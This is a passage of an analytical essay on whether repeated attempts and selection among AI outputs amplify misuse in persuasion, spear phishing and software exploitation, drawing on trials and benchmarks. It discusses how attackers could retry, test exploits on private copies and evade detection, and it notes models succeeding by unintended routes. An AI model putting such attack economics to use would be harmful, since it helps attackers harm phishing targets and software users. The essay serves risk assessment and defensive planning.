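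Immediate changes of opinion can also be a poor guide to lasting ones. When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. In a separate experiment, people gave an average of 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to an AI than after a neutral conversation, and 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A reward model trained on answers given just after a conversation may therefore select replies whose effects soon fade.

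### Phishing trials mostly compare single messages

Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a link or giving away information, and spear phishing tailors the email to its target. The trials mostly compare a single message from a model with a single message from a person, even though phishing seems well suited to studying selection because clicks are easy to record. All the models in these trials had further training after imitation.

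Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, 2024) emailed 101 people, mostly students and others connected with universities, who had agreed to receive marketing messages. Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, 2024) worked with a large university's security team to test GPT-4 against a communications professional. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, 2026) compared personalised and generic emails during security training at a German university.

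| Trial | Recipients | Clicks, model's emails | Clicks, expert's emails | Clicks, control or generic emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 54% | 54% | 12% |
| Bethany and colleagues | 9,129 | 12.2% | 10.9% | Not tested |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | 10.0% | 24.2% | 3.7% (model), 4.1% (human) |

The first trial, often cited as showing that AI matches human experts, had only about 25 people in each group, so a click rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 72%. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the model wrote a different one for each person. In a fourth group, a person checked the model's emails and sometimes edited them, but did not choose among several drafts, and 56% of recipients clicked.

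The second trial is much larger, but the model's small lead in it could still be chance. Bethany and colleagues tested three scenarios, each with one email from the model and one from the professional. Click rates depended far more on the scenario than on the author, ranging from about 5% in the least effective scenario to about 21% in the most effective. This supports the first premise of the amplification argument, that phishing messages vary a lot in effectiveness. But most of that variation was between scenarios, so someone who draws many drafts of the same scenario may see much less of it.

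In the third trial, the human expert did far better than the model. Czybik and colleagues used fairly small models that could run on their own hardware, and they expect stronger models to do better. The expert, a senior security researcher, took nearly 12 hours to produce 100 emails. The model's emails cost about three cents each.

This trial is also the only one of the three where researchers chose among a model's drafts. For the generic email, they had GPT-4o write three versions and picked one by their own judgement. The chosen email had a click rate of 3.7%, slightly lower than that of an ordinary human-written template. This is very weak evidence about selection, because there were only three drafts and nobody sent the other two.

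An attacker who needs only one person to click may have little use for a better message. If recipients respond independently, a click rate of 10% gives a 95% chance of at least one click among 29 people, and the expert's rate of 24.2% gives the same chance among 11. The attacker can therefore make up for a weaker email by sending it to more people. This gain comes from repeated attempts, as when a jailbreak prompt is sent many times, rather than from selection.

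### Ranking messages without sending them

Asking people to rank phishing messages is safer than sending them. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024; final version published August 2026) reports a pilot in which 25 volunteers each ranked 12 text messages written for them and marked the point above which they would click. They said they would click on 28% of GPT-4's messages and 21% of those by student authors, a difference that could be due to chance. The students were novices working under time pressure, so they are closer to typical demonstrators than to experts.

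This design provides the ranking that best-of-n needs, but only because the volunteers cooperated. A real attacker can't ask a target which of 12 messages is the most convincing. Sending all 12 wouldn't work either, because the first suspicious one would put the target on guard against the rest.

People may also act differently from how they say they would. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 working adults in the United States judged AI-written emails containing different amounts of detail about their work. Each of three increases in detail raised the odds of people saying they would click by 28%, or about twofold in total, although wrong or vague details made people suspicious. In the German field trial, the people with the most public information about them clicked least often, at 6.3% compared with over 12% for the other two groups. The groups may have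 differed in other ways, so the results don't contradict each other. But a verifier based on the survey might have ranked the field trial's emails badly.

A model can replace the human judges. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) used three language models to rate about 18,000 generated emails and compared them with about 4,000 real phishing messages. The generated emails scored higher for personalisation and believability, and people in a separate study found them less suspicious. The researchers didn't send any of the generated emails, so the ratings can't show whether the highest-scoring ones would get the most clicks.

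Earlier work by Qi and others, which Czybik and colleagues summarise, comes closest to automated selection. One model wrote emails and a second criticised them until it no longer flagged them as suspicious. Automated filters and human raters then classed the emails as deceptive and readable, but again nobody measured clicks.

A critic that rejects every suspicious draft may throw away effective ones, because an email can look obviously suspicious to a model and still get clicks. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. Some of the emails it caught had fooled people in their trial.

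Other researchers build models of the audience. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) has language models play employees who decide whether to click on an email, ignore it or report it. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compares simulated participants in persuasive conversations with 84 real ones. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026), a model scores two messages for their use of six persuasion strategies and predicts that the one with the higher average is more persuasive. Any of these models could serve as the verifier in best-of-n. How much it would help depends on how strongly its scores correlate with real people's responses to different versions of the same message, and measuring that correlation also requires real people.

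### The cost of human feedback

Such data can be expensive to collect. The reward model in the political experiments was trained on 56,283 conversations, which lasted about nine minutes on average. At £12 an hour, roughly what the 2026 study paid its participants, that many conversations would cost about £100,000. This is a one-off expense, since the finished reward model can score any number of replies without more participants. The data is also sensitive. Hackenburg and colleagues published only a few example transcripts, partly because others could use transcripts labelled with their outcomes to train persuasive models.

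Clicks look like a cheaper source of feedback, but each one carries very little information. Suppose 12% of people click on one version of an email and 15% on another. The number of recipients needed for each version is about

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two click rates. The factor 7.85 allows a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For 12% and 15%, this gives about 2,000 recipients per version. Comparing ten versions with the same number for each would take 20,000, more people than either university employed.

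Detecting smaller differences takes far more people. In the least effective of the three scenarios Bethany and colleagues tested, 4.84% of recipients clicked on the model's email and 4.47% clicked on the professional's. A trial would need about 50,000 recipients per email to establish that a difference of this size is real.

Selection can still help without this much certainty, because keeping the version with the most clicks is better than choosing at random. The gain depends on how much the versions' true click rates vary. Suppose ten versions have an average click rate of 12%, and each goes to 100 people. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, the version with the most clicks has an expected true rate of about 15%, compared with 16.6% for a perfect choice. If the standard deviation is only 1 point, the correlation between measured and true click rates is only about 0.3,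 and the chosen version's expected true rate is about 12.5%, a gain of half a point from 1,000 emails.

Clicks are also an imperfect sign of success. Only half of the recipients in the large university trial opened the email, so the other half gave no information about its text. Fewer than half of those who clicked then entered data, which is usually what an attacker wants. Data entry is rarer than clicking, so an attacker who counted it instead would need even more recipients. Detecting an improvement from 5% to 6.25%, the same proportional gain as from 12% to 15%, takes about 5,300 people per version.

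All of this testing exposes the attacker to detection. Automatic filters may miss individual messages, and the German university's filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it. But Czybik and colleagues point out that detection becomes feasible once a campaign shows recognisable patterns, and larger campaigns give defenders more examples. Recipients can also report suspicious emails. If each recipient independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting one, there is an 86% chance that at least one of 2,000 recipients will. With 20 recipients, the chance is only 2%.

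The attacker may also have little time to use the test results. Bethany and colleagues cite earlier research in which the average phishing campaign lasted 21 hours. A security team that has seen the test emails can block the winning version or warn staff about it, so a message that did well in the test may do much worse by the next day.

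## Repeated attempts at exploiting software

An exploit uses a flaw in software to do something the owner did not allow, such as reading private files or moving someone else's money. A program can usually check whether an exploit has worked, whereas the success of a phishing email depends on the person who reads it. A tester can put a random secret in a file that only the administrator may read, and any attempt that returns the secret has succeeded. For a smart contract, a program that holds and transfers money on a blockchain, the test is whether the attacker's balance has grown.

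These checks are close to the exact checker in the earlier mathematics, so repeated attempts should help a lot. But nearly all the models in these studies had further training after imitation, so most of the results show what selection adds to current models and are weak evidence about purely imitated skill.

### What a successful check confirms

Memory errors are especially easy to verify, because standard tools detect them when the program runs. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used such a tool to check its models' findings. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and all of them were real.

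A crash shows that software has a flaw, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could exploit it. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, found a flaw in the video library FFmpeg that people and automated tests had missed for 16 years, but Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Keeping every attempt that causes a crash will therefore include some that are of little use to an attacker.

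A check can also accept a success the tester didn't intend. In ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 known flaws, a model is given one flaw at a time and has to capture a secret. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview captured the secret on 226 tasks but used the intended flaw on only 157 of them. The other 69 don't count towards the main score, though they would be just as useful to a real attacker.

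### 400 attacks on the same target

Most studies of AI hacking run each model only a few times. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four models 100 times each against a server with three deliberately weak services. A run was a full success if the model exploited all three. The last column of the table is calculated from the success rates, assuming that runs are independent.

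| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | Runs that exploited at least one service | Runs needed for a 95% chance of full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 92 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 69 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 100 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 79 | 11 |

If an attacker can retry freely, the large gap between 85 and 25 successes in 100 runs means needing eleven runs instead of two for a 95% chance of at least one success. The attacker can also combine partial successes from different runs. The Qwen model exploited the three services in 44%, 42% and 79% of its runs. After five runs, it has a 76% chance of having exploited all three in a single run, but at least an 88% chance of having exploited each one at least once.

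The assumption that attempts are independent fit Claude poorly. Overloaded Anthropic servers cut short 39 of its 100 runs, and the other 61 all fully succeeded. The overload errors came in clusters, so an attacker who retried immediately would often have failed again for the same reason.

Retries worked well here because the target was easy. The prompt listed the stages of the attack and the tools to use, and the program running the models told them to keep going when they got stuck. The study shows that retries can make an unreliable attacker reliable, but it can't show whether they help with a flaw that a model can almost never exploit.

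The variation between runs is also a problem for defenders. Over 100 runs, GPT-4o-mini went through the stages of the attack in 98 different sequences, so a defence that looked for one familiar sequence would miss nearly all the attacks.

### Imitation, reinforcement learning and cost per success

In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to gain administrator rights on Linux computers, starting from an ordinary account. They first trained it to imitate 2,000 successful attempts by a larger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then used reinforcement learning to reward each verified success. They tested every version of the model 10 times on each of 12 new scenarios. A run could last up to 60 rounds, each made up of one reply from the model and the commands in it, but the main results count only successes within the first 20 rounds.

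| Model | Success within 20 rounds | Cost per run (cents) | Cost per success (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B at the start | 40.8% | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| After imitation | 79.2% | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| After imitation and RL | 93.3% | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.2% | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 17.6 | 17.6 |

The cost per success is the average cost of all runs, including failed ones, divided by the success rate. It fell by half during training because fewer runs failed, even though each run cost slightly more.

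Imitation produced most of the improvement, but the imitator still performed well below its demonstrator, as in the robot experiments. The experiment did not test imitation alone, because the Qwen model had already been trained to follow instructions, the demonstrator was another AI model, and Normann and colleagues used a checker to discard the demonstrator's failures before the imitation began. In earlier work, a professional tester with seven years' experience solved about 75% of the same scenarios, but the comparison with the models is only rough because the tester had roughly five minutes for each scenario and could use the internet.

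Retries could probably replace RL on 11 of the 12 scenarios. On the hardest of these, the imitator succeeded in 4 of 10 runs, so ten runs would give it a 99% chance of at least one success. On the twelfth, which used a kind of weakness left out of the training, it failed all 10 times, though that is compatible with a success rate as high as 26%. If the true rate is zero, unlimited retries would solve 91.7% of the scenarios, slightly less than the RL-trained model solved in single runs. The RL-trained model succeeded in 2 of 10 runs on the twelfth scenario, which would give it an 89% chance of at least one success in ten more.

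An average cost per success can hide such tasks. Suppose a run costs $10, and a model succeeds 80% of the time on one task and 1% of the time on another. If a tester runs both tasks equally often, the cost per success is about $25. But someone who needs both tasks done will spend an average of $12.50 on the first and $1,000 on the second.

RL also taught the model bad habits even though the checker was exact. When Normann and colleagues added a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds, success on new practice scenarios peaked at 90% and then fell to 75%. The model often tried familiar exploits before looking for evidence that they would work.

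### Reports that someone has to read

Many searches for flaws produce a written report instead of a working exploit, and a person then has to decide whether the report is correct. Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, measured how often such reports are wrong. He gave OpenAI's o3, a model trained with extensive RL, about 3,300 lines of code from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The code contained a flaw he had already found, and the model could read the code but not run it.

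In 100 runs, o3 reported the known flaw 8 times, found nothing 66 times and made 28 false reports (Heelan's figures add up to 102). So about 22% of its reports were true, and the formula for accepted attempts implies that more runs wouldn't improve that share. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never did.

When given about 12,000 lines of code, o3 found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs. But in the output of the other runs, Heelan found a report of a similar flaw that he hadn't known about. He estimated the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50. At that ratio, an expert who needs ten minutes to judge each output would spend more than eight hours to find one true report.

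Experts can also overlook good attempts. Heelan had proposed a fix for the flaw he found, but realised from the report on the new flaw that his fix was insufficient. When he went back to the earlier reports, he found that some contained the same mistake, while others correctly explained why such a fix would fail. Some of o3's attempts were better than his own, but he recognised them only once he knew what to look for. He doubted that he would otherwise have read every report carefully enough.

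In Anthropic's later searches, computers do much of this work. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview run the software it was examining and back up each report with a demonstration. A second copy of the model then judged whether the flaw was real and important. The demonstration tests whether the flaw exists, but deciding whether it is important still takes judgement.

### Searches over many programs

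Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 smart contracts that real attackers robbed between 2020 and 2025. Models attack a simulated copy of the blockchain, and an exploit counts if it raises the attacker's balance by at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's currency, which excludes tiny gains from ordinary trading.

Ten models, with up to eight runs each, together exploited 207 of the contracts. Nearly half remained unsolved after as many as 80 attempts. Extra runs helped newer models less than they helped models from a year earlier. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the newer models finding their best approach more efficiently.

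Every contract in the benchmark had a flaw, whereas a real attacker spends most of the money on targets that have none. To measure this cost, the researchers ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per run, and found two exploitable contracts. Each success therefore cost $1,738 and yielded an average simulated theft of $1,847, for an average profit of $109.

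Eight runs per contract would have cost about $27,800. If exploits had the same average value, the search would have needed about 15 successful ones to break even. Repeated attempts can therefore produce more successes and still lose money, unless the attacker has a cheap way to pick promising targets first.

Mythos Preview searched OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in about 1,000 runs that cost under $20,000 in total. The search turned up a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash the machine remotely, along with several dozen lesser findings. The run that found the main flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be, so the cost of finding the flaw includes the runs that missed it.

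Anthropic had each of these runs focus on a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws, so the runs were not 1,000 draws from the same distribution. This avoids finding the same flaw hundreds of times, but we can infer little from the number of runs about the chance of success on any one file.

### Longer attempts or more of them

The UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget per attempt raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, the average run cost around $10, and none cost more than $60.

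Longer simulated attacks gave similar results. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on an attack with 32 steps and another with 7. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Bowley (2026) reports in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that the best run by Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 of the 32 steps, cost about $80 and took around ten hours.

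During a long attempt, the model repeatedly tries a command, sees whether it worked and tries something else, so the target's response provides a form of step-level selection. This probably explains a finding from later AISI work, reported by The Decoder, that extra computation helps most when models can check their own work, for example by testing an exploit. On a benchmark of medical questions, by contrast, all the models stopped improving within the standard budget.

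Past a certain budget, starting a new run is better than continuing the old one. AISI found that as the budget for a run grows, the cost per success falls at first. It then rises, because in some runs the model has already made a fatal mistake or is following a useless idea. Suppose a model solves a task 30% of the time for $10 and 36% of the time for $20. With two independent $10 runs, at least one would succeed 51% of the time for the same $20.

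Average success rates can't show whether one long run is better than many short ones. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which is also enough for 25 short runs. If every task had a 5% success rate, 25 short runs would solve 72% of them. But if the model always solved the same 5% of tasks and never the rest, 25 short runs would still solve only 5%, and the long run would be far better. Models solved some tasks only late in a run, which suggests that some work doesn't fit into a short attempt.

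### Weaker models with more runs

If failures cost only money, a weaker model is the better choice as long as its price is lower by a larger factor than its success rate. One run of Claude Opus 4.7 cost as much as about 88 runs of Normann and colleagues' small RL-trained model. The small model would therefore be cheaper per success even on a task that it solved once in 50 attempts and Claude solved every time.

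The difference in success rates can be much larger on harder exploits. Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. According to Rathod (2026), Mythos Preview made 250 attempts, five at each of 50 crashes, so its success rate was 72%. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded in 2 of every 300 attempts on every crash, it would have needed about 190 attempts per crash for a 72% chance of at least one exploit. But its successes probably came from unusually easy crashes, and 190 attempts would probably have produced nothing on many of the others. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so neither model's success rate applies to attacks on real users.

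ExploitBench provides stronger evidence of tasks where the success rate stays at zero. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A program checks for 16 abilities, from triggering the flaw to taking full control of V8. Cheng and colleagues report that all the models could reach or trigger the flaws. With six attempts at each flaw, Mythos Preview took full control for 21 of the 41, and no other model in the same setup did so for any of them.

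No success in 246 attempts suggests that a model's average success rate is below about 1.2%. The model could still succeed occasionally in thousands of attempts. But taking control requires several difficult steps in a row, and if a model rarely completes any one of them, its chance of completing them all can be far too small for retries to help. Another model took full control for two of the flaws when it used a proprietary set of tools, so better tools helped where extra attempts had not.

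The evidence is weaker for smart contracts. In a 2026 version of SCONE-bench, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts, including one that every other model failed to exploit in eight attempts each. Eight failures by one model are compatible with a success rate as high as 31%, so a few dozen more attempts might well have succeeded.

These comparisons date from May 2026 or earlier, and models have improved since. A task that one model never solves in repeated attempts may be routine for its successor. In AISI's multi-step tests, each new generation of models did better than the previous one with the same budget.

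### When failed attempts have consequences

In most of these tests, the attacker could fail without anyone noticing. In AISI's simulated networks, a later version of Mythos Preview completed one attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a harder one in 3 of 10. If attempts are independent, nine attempts at the harder attack would give a 96% chance of at least one success. But the networks were small and undefended, and the attacker started with access to them.

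Failed attempts on a real network can leave traces. When AISI had models attack a copy of its systems, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the activity as a security event, but a more advanced monitor flagged repeated attempts. An attacker may therefore be able to retry with little risk of detection unless the organisation is well monitored.

Detection hurts weak models most, for the same reason that account bans do. If each failure has a 10% chance of getting the attacker excluded, a model that succeeds on 25% of attempts has a 77% chance of getting in before exclusion. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has only a 9% chance, even though it would almost certainly succeed eventually if its failures went undetected.

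An attacker with a copy of the target can avoid this problem by failing in private and using only the successful exploit on the real system. Anyone can download open-source software, and the code of many smart contracts is public. Cheng and colleagues point out that an attacker may get only one attempt at a real target, so reliability matters. Mythos Preview built an almost perfectly reliable exploit for a V8 flaw whose publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. An attacker could select for reliability by running each candidate many times on a copy.

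Copying a company's whole network is much harder, because an outsider doesn't know which programs the company runs or how its staff have set them up. Keeping source code secret offers less protection than it used to. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could also find and exploit flaws in software without seeing its source code. Attackers may not need any of this, because the most common and successful attacks still target people, as Bowley notes.

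### Defenders who run the search first

Software makers can run the same search before attackers do, with full access to the code and no need to avoid detection. Suppose every run has the same small chance of finding a certain flaw, and attacker and defender make the same number of runs. If each side has a chance x of finding the flaw, the chance that only the attacker finds it is x(1−x), which is at most 25%. If the defender makes five times as many runs, the maximum falls to about 7%.

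But large programs have many flaws, and an attacker may need only one. With 40 independent flaws at that 7% maximum, the attacker would have a 94% chance of finding at least one that the defender had missed. The calculation also assumes that defenders fix whatever they find, and fixing flaws has turned out to be slower than finding them.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview to search their own software for vulnerabilities. In its tests, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although the model didn't find entirely new kinds of flaw.

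Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By late May, the search had produced 23,019 candidate flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% to be real, but confirmed the high or critical rating for only 62.4%. This is a far better ratio of true to false reports than Heelan had a year earlier, but a person still had to assess each report. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

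In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to check its claims. Anthropic explained that maintainers usually have 90 days before details become public, and that many fixes were still to come. As of May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported, or 14%. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities and knew of patches for 629, or 12%, so the number of fixes had grown only about as fast as the number of reports.

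Outside checks also give a less favourable picture of the reports. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 202 fixed findings and 245 withdrawn ones on Anthropic's public list after about five months. This comparison may be too harsh, since withdrawing a report can take less time than fixing a flaw, and more than 2,000 other reports were still open. The difference in severity ratings is harder to dismiss. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. For the widely used program curl, five reports yielded one confirmed vulnerability.

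Organisations can patch their own code faster. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes this speed largely to the companies not having to go through volunteer maintainers. Some software has nobody to fix it. After finding one of the two new flaws in their smart-contract search, Xiao and colleagues could not find a way to contact the developer. Four days later, a real attacker used the flaw to take about $1,000.
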